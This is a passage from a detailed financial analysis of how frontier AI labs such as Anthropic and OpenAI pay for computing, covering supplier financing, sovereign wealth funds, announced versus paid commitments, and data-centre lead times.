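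Investors reacted more positively to the call itself. CoreWeave's shares rose 9% in overnight trading and those of Nebius, another neocloud, rose more than 10%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Investors seem to have feared that Nvidia would withdraw its financing completely. Both the earlier fall and this rise suggest that these companies' access to money depends heavily on Nvidia's decisions.

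Nvidia's plan to attract outside lenders has also stalled. In August Huang announced that Apollo, Blackstone and other firms would provide up to $500 billion to finance customers' purchases. The firms had signed only statements of intent and had provided none of the money by late November, finanzen.ch reports. Huang had wanted Nvidia to guarantee up to 25% of project costs, but investors were asking for more. Broadcom had guaranteed a far larger share of Anthropic's June deal.

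### How much suppliers could afford

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia generates about $175 billion of free cash flow a year. Broadcom reported about $27 billion for its 2025 financial year and has grown since, so together they could generate roughly $200 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet add little, because their free cash flow has turned negative.

| Share of the $200 billion invested in labs | Money per year | What it could pay for |
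|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $50 billion | A threefold rise in training budget at two labs |
| Half | $100 billion | Most of a tenfold rise at one lab |
| All | $200 billion | Nearly a tenfold rise at two labs |

The calculation uses Anthropic's $12 billion baseline and assumes the labs rent their computing. A quarter is probably closest to what the suppliers would accept. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, but over more than a year. Its shareholders also expect dividends and buybacks, and it has promised its own suppliers $390 billion for memory and other parts.

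Guarantees could support more computing for each dollar at risk. Suppose Nvidia limits its total guarantees to one year's free cash flow. After the existing $118 billion, it would have room for another $57 billion. How much borrowing that supports depends on the share that lenders want Nvidia to cover:

| Share of the debt Nvidia guarantees | New borrowing it could support |
|---|---|
| 25% | about $230 billion |
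| 50% | about $115 billion |
| 85% | about $67 billion |

At 25%, the new borrowing would cover the roughly $200 billion of construction needed for a threefold rise at two labs, but at 85% it wouldn't cover a threefold rise at even one. In every row, it falls far short of the $430 billion needed for a tenfold rise at a single lab, so other guarantors or unsecured money would have to supply the rest.

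These limits depend on Nvidia's cash flow staying high, which depends on AI spending. If its free cash flow halved, the guarantees it has already given would exceed a year of that reduced cash flow, and by the same rule it couldn't give any more.

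## Sovereign wealth funds and state-backed investors

Sovereign wealth funds are state-owned investment funds that get most of their money from oil, gas or trade surpluses. Nearly everything they put into AI is therefore net new capital, unlike most of what suppliers invest. Their combined assets passed $15 trillion in 2025, according to the research firm Global SWF (2026). That is about 35 times the $430 billion of construction that a tenfold rise in one lab's training budget could require.

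Gulf sovereign wealth funds invest only a small part of their assets each year. Global SWF counted $119 billion of new investments by seven large Gulf funds in 2025, a little over 2% of the roughly $5 trillion that Gulf funds manage. Some of that money went to property, power stations and a video-game company.

### From total assets to available cash

Most of a fund's assets are already invested in companies, buildings and projects, so it often has to sell some of them before it can make a new investment. Its government may want money from it for the state budget. Many funds also limit how much they invest in any one company, country or type of asset.

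Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) shows how much difference this makes. It had $905 billion of assets at the end of 2025. Converted to dollars, the breakdown in Okaz's *2.57 تريليون ريال استثمارات «PIF» المحلية.. 76% من إجمالي الأصول* is $685 billion invested in Saudi Arabia, $177 billion abroad and $35 billion in the treasury portfolio, treated here as cash. PIF expects to recover the other $8 billion from other bodies.

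To estimate what PIF could newly invest abroad in one year, suppose that:

- it can sell a fifth of its foreign investments without accepting poor prices;
- it keeps half of its treasury portfolio in reserve;
- it borrows $34 billion, as much as it raised in international debt in 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *عائد صندوق الاستثمارات العامة السعودي يتراجع إلى 120 مليار دولار في 2025*;
- its 2025 profit of $17 billion recurs and all arrives as cash, which is generous;
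- it spends $37 billion at home, the yearly midpoint of a Moody's forecast in EnterpriseAM's *Moody’s sees Saudi Arabia reprioritizing toward projects that generate liquidity sooner* (2026);
- a tenth of its debt of nearly $200 billion falls due.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | | $905 billion |
| Investments in Saudi Arabia | −$685 billion | $220 billion |
| Money to recover from other bodies | −$8 billion | $212 billion |
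| Foreign investments it can't sell in time | −$141 billion | $71 billion |
| Treasury reserve | −$18 billion | $53 billion |
| New borrowing | +$34 billion | $87 billion |
| Profit | +$17 billion | $104 billion |
| Spending in Saudi Arabia | −$37 billion | $67 billion |
| Debt repayments | −$20 billion | $47 billion |

PIF could therefore invest about 5% of its total assets, and it has already promised much of that. Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital* puts the cost of its purchase of the games company Electronic Arts at nearly $29 billion. If PIF paid all of that in the same year, it would have $18 billion left for every other foreign investment. If no company could receive more than a quarter of the remainder, one lab could get at most $4.5 billion, or 0.5% of PIF's assets. That would pay for about a fifth of a threefold rise in Anthropic's training budget for one year.

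The result depends heavily on how much PIF is willing to sell. Selling two-fifths of its foreign investments would add another $35 billion. PIF is also an extreme case because it keeps so much of its money at home. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which manages about $1.1 trillion, has virtually no domestic investments, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. ADIA could probably free a much larger share of its assets.

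### What the main funds have bought

Estimates of sovereign investment in AI differ so much that the totals are a poor guide to what labs received. Global SWF counted $21 billion from all state-owned investors over six years. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*, also using Global SWF's data, gives $66 billion for AI and "digitalisation" in 2025 alone. Hindustan Times' *War will drain the Gulf’s $6trn treasure chest* puts Emirati and Saudi spending on AI start-ups and data centres at about $140 billion. The larger figures evidently include much more than investment in AI labs. Individual deals are a better guide, although investors often don't disclose their share of a round.

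| Investor | Investment | Date | Instrument | Whether paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Part of Anthropic's $30 billion and $65 billion rounds | February and May 2026 | New private shares | Very probably |
| MGX | Part of OpenAI's $122 billion round | March 2026 | New private shares | Possibly in stages |
| MGX and partners | Aligned Data Centers, about $40 billion | Agreed October 2025, since completed | Purchase of a company | Yes |
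| Mubadala | $12.9 billion in AI and digitalisation | 2025 | Mixed | Counted as invested |
| Humain | $3 billion in xAI | February 2026 | New private shares | Apparently |
| PIF | $23.3 billion of SpaceX | Held in September 2026 | Listed shares | Yes, though this is the market value |
| Qatar Investment Authority | $4 billion in AI and digitalisation | 2025 | Mixed | Counted as invested |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | $6 billion in AI and digitalisation | 2025 | Mixed | Counted as invested |
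| GIC | Part of Anthropic's $30 billion round | February 2026 | New private shares | Very probably |
| Temasek | Smaller part of the same round | February 2026 | New private shares | Very probably |

MGX is the most important of these investors for the labs. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund with $385 billion, and the AI company G42 founded it in 2024. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and that it bought more Anthropic shares in the November listing.

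MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion by the end of the first day of trading. If MGX had bought all of it in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, it would have paid roughly $7 billion. That estimate would be higher if MGX bought some shares later, at higher prices, and lower if it bought some earlier. The gain gives Anthropic no new money, and MGX would have to sell shares or borrow against them to invest the gain elsewhere.

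MGX also invests other people's money. It closed a $49 billion fund this year with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, and plans to spend around $10 billion a year, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. Investors in such a fund promise money and pay when the manager asks for it, usually within weeks, so MGX can act quickly even when Abu Dhabi's oil income falls. But MGX had already invested in 14 companies through the fund, so less than $49 billion remains.

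Mubadala's total is uncertain. EnterpriseAM, using a narrower count, puts its 2025 AI spending at $4.9 billion, compared with $12.9 billion in the table. Even the lower figure includes a $1.4 billion funding round at Crusoe, an AI data-centre company, that Mubadala shared with other investors.

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which PIF launched in 2025. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI should convert into SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics. Arab News reports that PIF itself held $23.25 billion of SpaceX shares at the end of September, or 80% of the American shares it must disclose (*SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund's US stock investments*). SpaceX plans to spend part of the money it raised in its listing on AI computing.

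PIF recently sold 49% of Humain to the state oil company Saudi Aramco, but accounts differ on whether PIF or Humain receives the money. It can pay for chips only if it goes to Humain. Hindustan Times' *Saudi Arabia’s $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* describes $2.6 billion as the sale price, which would go to PIF. PocketGamer.biz's *Saudi PIF explores new fundraising options to unlock cash from portfolio companies* reports that Aramco will invest $2.6 billion in Humain this year.

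The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI. The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) seems to prefer infrastructure, and has invested in the partnership that bought Aligned. EnterpriseAM counts only $6.5 billion of total KIA investment in 2025. Either KIA put almost all its new money into AI and digitalisation that year, or EnterpriseAM's total follows different rules from the count of KIA's AI and digitalisation investment.

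Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's February round (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). GIC has moved steadily towards the United States. The Americas made up 53% of its portfolio in March 2026, up from 44% two years earlier, according to IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026). Rising American share prices may explain some of the increase. Temasek, the other large Singaporean investor, also has money in the Aligned partnership. Singapore's funds invested $31 billion in 2025, about a quarter of the Gulf total.

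Norway's fund is larger than any of these, at about $2 trillion, but it can provide much less money to an AI lab. It mostly owns listed shares, roughly in proportion to a world index, and its rules keep it out of most unlisted companies. On average, it holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If $120 billion of Anthropic stock traded freely, a 1.5% holding would cost $1.8 billion, and most of that would go to other shareholders rather than Anthropic unless the fund bought in the listing itself.

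### Which investments can raise a training budget

Investors help a lab most directly by buying new shares, because the lab receives cash that it can spend on any available computing. If MGX put its entire $10 billion a year into new Anthropic shares, it would cover about 40% of a threefold rise in the training budget, or 9% of a tenfold rise. In practice, MGX divides its money between rival labs, data centres and other companies.

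Funds also buy existing shares, and the money goes to the previous owner. In March 2024 a Mubadala company agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MGX has taken part in similar sales of OpenAI shares, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026).

The same distinction applies to data centres. Most of the $40 billion for Aligned bought existing sites and contracts. The buyers then committed another $5 billion to expansion, which can add computing capacity. If lenders supplied about two-thirds of the cost, as in the earlier example of the weaker tenant with six-year chips, $5 billion of equity would support about $14 billion of sites, or nearly half a gigawatt, on which a lab would still have to pay rent.

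GIC and Mubadala joined talks in February about buying STT GDC, an Asian data-centre company, for more than $10 billion, according to Global SWF. Temasek owns the seller, so a purchase by GIC would move money from one Singaporean state investor to another without adding any chips, though Temasek could reinvest the money.

A fund can also build data centers in its own country. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The partners announced it in May 2025 and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At $30 billion a gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion, and OpenAI would pay about $1.5 billion a year in fees. The whole site would cost $30 billion, with fees of $7.5 billion a year, about 15% of the additional $50 billion needed to triple OpenAI's estimated $25 billion training budget.

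Stargate UAE means OpenAI doesn't have to raise that capital itself, but OpenAI can train there only if it has enough chips at the site and is willing to keep its most valuable models abroad. The site may mostly serve customers in the region. Humain, whose plans are at an earlier stage, has signed a memorandum with the Saudi telecom company stc for a joint venture of up to one gigawatt. At the same price, a full gigawatt would cost more than ten times Aramco's $2.6 billion.

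### The Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran struck its Gulf neighbours. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, so Gulf exporters couldn't sell much of their oil even as its price rose. Fortune (2026) reported that an interim deal in June promised free passage. But attacks continued, and missiles from Yemen's Houthis damaged PIF's headquarters in November.

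Many analysts expected the Gulf funds to pull back. Patterson argued in the spring that Gulf governments would bring money home for repairs and defence, and that no other pool of state capital could easily replace it. The World Bank cut its forecast for Gulf growth in 2026 to 1.3%, from 4.4% the year before, according to Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing*.

Gulf sovereign funds kept investing during the Iran war. They invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, reports that nearly half of the money so far has gone to the United States and that Global SWF expects $136 billion for the whole year, which would require about $82 billion in the second half. Of the five most active Gulf funds, only QIA had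 slowed its investing by June, by about $2 billion a quarter, according to The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026).

Some of these deals were probably under way before the war. Governments have also borrowed to cover their deficits instead of emptying their funds. Saudi Arabia expects a deficit of about $65 billion this year, or 4.9% of its economy, and plans further deficits of roughly $50 billion a year until 2029. It intends to pay for them with bonds and loans, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi deficits set to persist through 2029* (2026).

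PIF has less room for new investments than it did before the war. The government has sharply cut the new money it gives the fund, Hindustan Times reports, and PIF's debt has reached 21% of its assets, above the 10% to 15% typical of large sovereign funds. In April its governor said foreign investments would fall from 30% to 20% of the total. They were already at about 20% at the end of 2025, so the new limit doesn't force PIF to sell anything, but it leaves little room for new foreign investments. PIF has nevertheless put about a tenth of its assets into Electronic Arts, SpaceX and Paramount, which suggests its leaders may make exceptions for deals they want.

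A longer war could still reduce how much the other funds invest in AI. During the pandemic, Abu Dhabi and Kuwait withdrew 3% to 4% of the assets of their largest funds, or about $49 billion together. The same proportion of all Gulf funds' assets would be $170 billion to $230 billion, more than the funds expect to invest this year. They could raise that money by selling bonds and listed shares, but they would have less to put into labs. They would probably keep their existing AI investments, because private stakes and data centres are much harder to sell, but stop making new ones.

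### Political limits

US export controls affect Gulf investors more when they build data centres at home than when they buy shares. A company needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, so money alone isn't enough to equip a data centre there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain. At about two kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it, G42's allowance would use roughly 70 megawatts, about a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. G42 needs further licences to fill the rest of that phase.

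The licences have also pushed Gulf money towards the United States. In the 2025 agreement on the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. If it keeps that promise, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will require roughly twice the capital, but half of the computing will be in the United States, where American labs can use it most easily.

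Foreign-investment review matters more for large stakes in American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can block a purchase that threatens national security or attach conditions to it. A full review can take about three and a half months, but a fund that buys 1% or 2% of a lab, without a board seat or access to technical secrets, can usually avoid a long review. The rules therefore make small passive investments easier, which suits labs that want money without a powerful new owner.

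Anthropic first ruled out Gulf money on national-security and moral grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In a July 2025 memo published by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and told staff that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted the funds to invest without gaining influence. That may be hard to guarantee if a lab comes to depend on the same investors for its next funding round. SWP's *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (2026) describes close links between Gulf funds and their governments' foreign policy.

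The governments have few alternatives, however. Semafor argues that Gulf investors won't move tens of billions of dollars to non-American competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic because none exist. Nairametrics reports that an Emirati group even joined OpenAI's difficult autumn round. The funds' own budgets seem to have reduced sovereign investment more than political objections have.

### Other state money

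China mostly supports AI through state funds and banks that finance its chip industry. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. In 2024, six state banks promised roughly a third of that and expected to pay it over ten years. If the other investors pay at the same pace, the fund will receive less than $5 billion a year. The fund will help Chinese chipmakers, but Chinese labs will benefit only through the supply of chips.

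Western governments often guarantee loans rather than make them. In November, PIF borrowed €2.8 billion from 25 banks with a guarantee from Italy's export-credit agency, given to help Italian companies win business. The American government has also bought shares directly. By the end of August 2025, it had paid Intel $5.7 billion for part of its stake in the company. Intel makes chips, so this money too reaches labs only indirectly.

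European public funding for labs is much smaller. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, joined a €1.7 billion round at the French lab Mistral in September 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment company ASML supplied €1.3 billion of it, so Bpifrance and all the other investors paid at most €400 million combined. Bpifrance, Mistral and MGX also plan a campus in France of up to three gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. At $30 billion a gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $90 billion, nearly twice the size of MGX's whole fund.

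## Announced commitments compared with money spent

A company can announce a three-gigawatt campus years before anyone pays for it. A total that combines such plans with rent a lab must pay unconditionally is a poor guide to how much is being spent. A more useful measure is how close the money is to paying for chips that a lab can train on.

### A scale of firmness

| Stage | What has happened | Example |
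|---|---|---|
| Stated ambition | A company has named a sum but owes nothing | Stargate's $500 billion |
| Letter of intent | Two parties have agreed an outline, which normally binds neither | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| Conditional contract | Payment depends on a later event, or one side can cancel | Anthropic's $125 billion to $150 billion of chip capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
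| Binding contract | The buyer owes a minimum sum | Anthropic's $110 billion deal with Amazon |
| Cash received | Investors have paid the lab, which may not have spent the money | The $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by 30 June 2026 |
| Cash paid | A lab or a data-centre owner has paid its suppliers | Alphabet's $132 billion of capex in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Working chips | The computers are running | The SpaceX chips that Anthropic began renting in May 2026 |

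A deal can skip stages. Amazon's board can approve a bigger budget, and the company can start paying for equipment without a letter of intent or an outside investor. A deal can also be at several stages at once. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is binding until early 2027 and cancelable after that, and some of its chips are already working.

A lab that rents computing mostly pays as the capacity becomes available, so for the lab the last two stages arrive almost together.

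### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's 10 November filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A version from eight days earlier listed $895.4 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Some of the payments run to 2045.

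Earlier reports gave much lower totals because they counted fewer deals. A confidential draft from September gave a total of at least $518 billion, to be spent with six partners over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic blacked out the total in its first public prospectus, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion that combined firm and potential spending.

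Anthropic can leave some of the contracts much more easily than others. The table groups the deals that Tom's Hardware found in the October prospectus.

| What Anthropic owes | Contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum sum, whether or not it uses the capacity | Google, $114.5 billion; Amazon, $110 billion; Microsoft, $44.9 billion | $269 billion |
| Rent on leases that neither side can cancel except after a default | Broadcom | $161 billion |
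| Payment as capacity or hardware arrives, with few ways out | Nscale, up to $44.6 billion; AMD, over $20 billion; part of Lambda, $6.4 billion | about $71 billion |
| Payment only if certain conditions are met | Google and other providers of Google-designed chips, $125 billion to $150 billion; the rest of Lambda, $34.9 billion | $160 billion to $185 billion |
| Payment until either side gives 90 days' notice, once initial periods end | SpaceX | up to $121 billion |

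Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds. Anthropic can leave most of these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them, and it doesn't have to pay Microsoft for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

The first two rows, which are the firmest commitments, come to $431 billion, or a little over half of the total. In September they came to $414 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion total. Anthropic's listed deals grew by at least $264 billion between the two documents, but these two rows grew by only $17 billion. Nearly everything Anthropic signed or disclosed in those weeks was conditional, cancelable or payable only on delivery.

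Anthropic has also signed contracts much faster than it has spent money. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. The increase was more than 20 times what it spent on computing in those six months.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. That is about four times Anthropic's annualized computing bill for the first half of 2026 ($17.9 billion), but only about 1.8 times the annualized bill for the third quarter, when spending rose sharply.

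The $70.7 billion pays for serving customers as well as for training. Anthropic would have to spend just over half of it on training and research to triple the $12 billion training baseline. In the first half of 2026, it devoted about two-thirds of its computing to training and research. The contracts for a threefold rise may therefore already exist. If so, whether the rise happens within the year would depend on suppliers delivering on time and on how much capacity customers use.

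### Stargate

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, with $100 billion to be deployed immediately. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX were expected to share the cost (CNA). By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed a plan with Oracle for 4.5 of the project's 10 gigawatts (Jacobs, 2025, *OpenAI forecasts massive $115 billion cash burn by 2029*).

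It is hard to work out how much the partners have paid, because two of them are private and the public ones don't have to report Stargate separately from their other spending. Working capacity gives a rough check. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected the first large site, in Abilene, Texas, to pass one gigawatt in July 2026. If it did, Stargate had a tenth of its planned capacity running after 18 months of a 48-month plan. The plan implies $50 billion a gigawatt, so this would be about $50 billion of working equipment.

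The date was a forecast, and the project may have slipped. The Financial Times reported that several large American sites, including some for OpenAI, would finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied the delays. The estimate came from SynMax, a firm that analyses satellite images, which can show construction progress but not the reason for a delay.

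Abilene also makes Stargate look faster than it was, because construction there began around 2024, before the partners announced the project. Later sites won't have the head start that the first gigawatt had. Counting only running capacity, however, leaves out the money already paid for unfinished sites, which could be tens of billions of dollars. If Abilene is on schedule, the partners have probably spent well over $50 billion, but the evidence is too thin for a closer estimate.

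### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and its cash burn

By late 2025 OpenAI said it had about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over roughly eight years. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) calls this a cloud investment commitment, but the total seems to have included both firm cloud contracts and looser plans, such as the letter of intent with Nvidia. Its parts therefore belong at different stages of the scale.

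OpenAI's private forecasts are more useful because they give dates. In early 2026 the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). If the forecast covers the five years from 2026, training would average $88 billion a year, about three and a half times OpenAI's estimated training budget for 2026. The $665 billion is consistent with the $1.4 trillion, which covers several more years and probably involves larger payments towards the end.

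OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn, the amount by which its cash spending exceeds its cash income, have changed several times:

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash burn in 2026 | Cash burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion |
| Late 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

The last row comes from The Information's report of 1 December, cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure is more than five times the first forecast.

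OpenAI's planned spending for 2027 appears to have risen even though its cash burn forecast for that year fell, because it also raised its 2027 revenue forecast from about $62 billion to $105 billion. Revenue plus cash burn gives a rough estimate of total spending, since a company's money must come from revenue, savings or investors. By that measure, planned spending rose from $119 billion to $145 billion for 2027 and from $55 billion to $80 billion for 2026.

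Some of the growth in training budgets will cover higher prices for the same hardware rather than more computing. OpenAI has described the rise in its hardware costs as unprecedented, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026).

OpenAI still had over $100 billion of cash at the end of September, enough for more than two years at its current burn rate. Its difficult autumn funding round had brought in about $15 billion by early December, which would pay for another four months. OpenAI is also considering borrowing, but its lack of a credit rating could make the debt expensive, according to ynet (2026).

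OpenAI has also disclosed the electric power its data centres can draw. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts this into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, including what it rents from Microsoft, so it doesn't measure progress on Stargate or the $1.4 trillion.

### How much of an announcement becomes spending

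The fraction of an announcement that turns into spending can be written as a conversion ratio:

conversion ratio = money spent by a date ÷ money announced for that date

| Announcement | Announced for the date | Spent by the date | Conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's March 2025 investment in OpenAI, by the end of 2025 | $30 billion | $30 billion | 100% |
| Amazon's capex for 2026, as planned in February | $200 billion | $220 billion expected | 110% |
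| OpenAI's total spending for 2026, as forecast early in the year | about $55 billion | about $80 billion expected | about 145% |
| Anthropic's contracts, for the year to 30 September 2027 | $70.7 billion | not yet known | not yet known |
| Stargate, by January 2029 | $500 billion | not yet known | not yet known |
| OpenAI's $1.4 trillion | no yearly schedule | not applicable | cannot be calculated |

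In the three cases considered here, a large company set a spending figure for the next year or so and then spent at least that much. That is a small sample, and OpenAI's figure was an internal forecast. Spending more than planned can also be a bad sign if higher prices caused it.

Anthropic's ratio could end up above or below 100%. If its computing bill stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would spend about $40 billion in the year to September 2027, or 56% of what falls due. That would mean either that suppliers had delivered late or that Anthropic was paying for things its computing bill leaves out. If the bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would come to about $101 billion, or 143% of what falls due. Anthropic would have to get the extra $30 billion of computing from new contracts or cancelable ones.

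The ratio of spending to commitments is useful only when both sums refer to the same date. Anthropic's yearly computing bill of $17.9 billion is 2% of its $900.9 billion of commitments, but most of the payments fall due later, so the low figure doesn't show a failure to deliver. For example, the minimum payments under Anthropic's $30 billion Azure deal cover a period that began in November 2026, a year after the announcement. In October 2026 the ratio of minimum payments to the headline figure was therefore zero, although neither company had missed a deadline. By then the minimum had grown to $44.9 billion.

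Averaging a long commitment over its full term can also mislead. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments averages about $47 billion a year over the 19 years to 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the first year.

Money that lenders have promised may also take a long time to reach suppliers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 lenders had promised nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, according to Epoch AI. But the $34.5 billion for chips comes in about 16 instalments, and suppliers should have received only about $24 billion of it by summer 2027. Even if developers have spent all of the $15.2 billion for buildings by then, about a fifth of the debt will still be unspent.

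Construction has fallen behind schedule more often than spending has. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* reports that 26% of the data-centre capacity expected in 2025 missed its target date, a conversion ratio of about 74% in capacity rather than dollars. Introl sells services to the industry, and its figure includes many projects unrelated to frontier labs, but the SynMax estimate for 2026 also suggests that delays are common.

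### Why working chips come later

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the time from planning a project to deploying the finished AI model at different levels of spending. The estimates assume that larger projects run into slower physical constraints.

| What the developer has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent existing chips | under $30 million | almost none |
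| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds about a year to the lead time. The delay also slows investment, because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. At the growth rate of the time, 2.2-fold a year, a lab would have reached a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2030. The longer lead times moved Epoch AI's estimate to about 2035. It was confident about the direction of the effect but thought the delay could be half as long.

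The slowdown has not yet appeared at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (updated November 2026) reports that such sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Anthropic's computing bill has also kept growing much faster than 2.2-fold a year. But lead times could still slow growth later, since today's sites mostly reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025, and a lab can grow for a while by taking over capacity that someone else has built.

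Estimates of data centre construction times vary partly because they start at different points. The sites Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Epoch AI dates the start from permits or satellite images of land clearing. If it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit it out and install the racks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, finds that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data centre. That includes the time needed to get permits and a power connection, much of which passes before anyone clears the site.

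Getting power often takes longest. A new 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, takes seven years on average, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Most manufacturers need two to four years to supply the large transformers that change the voltage between the grid and the site. In Texas, large users had asked for about 410 gigawatts of connections by April 2026, but developers will never build many of those projects.

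A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site. According to Observer, the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report. The sum is small compared with the cost of the chips, and could be well worth paying if it gets a site running a year earlier.

When chip factories have spare capacity, chips arrive faster than power connections. Epoch AI puts the wait for tens of thousands of chips at about six months. If factories are full, chipmakers need new manufacturing equipment, which takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and more time to install. Memory shortages can cause similar delays, which helps explain why Nvidia has promised its suppliers so much money in advance. Anthropic says it buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it.

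These steps overlap, so the total delay is usually shorter than their combined length. A developer can order transformers while waiting for permits, and chips during construction. The slowest step then determines the opening date, so extra money helps only if it speeds up that step. Determined owners can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

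### Renting existing capacity from SpaceX

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how quickly a lab can spend money when the chips already exist. The first agreement, in May 2026, gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*. Later that month the companies added capacity at a second site, Colossus II. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), lists the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while capacity was building up. Anthropic was therefore due to start paying the full fee within two months of signing.

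Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the value of Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX at nearly $45 billion. By September it had grown to as much as $84.5 billion. Further agreements, the last in October, raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Anthropic expects the full capacity in December, about seven months after the first agreement. The monthly bill should then reach about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the original fee.

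Epoch AI's table associated quick rentals with sums below $30 million. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth up to 4,000 times as much, so Anthropic has rented existing chips at a scale that Epoch AI assumed would require new buildings. It could do this because SpaceX had already spent the money and waited for construction.

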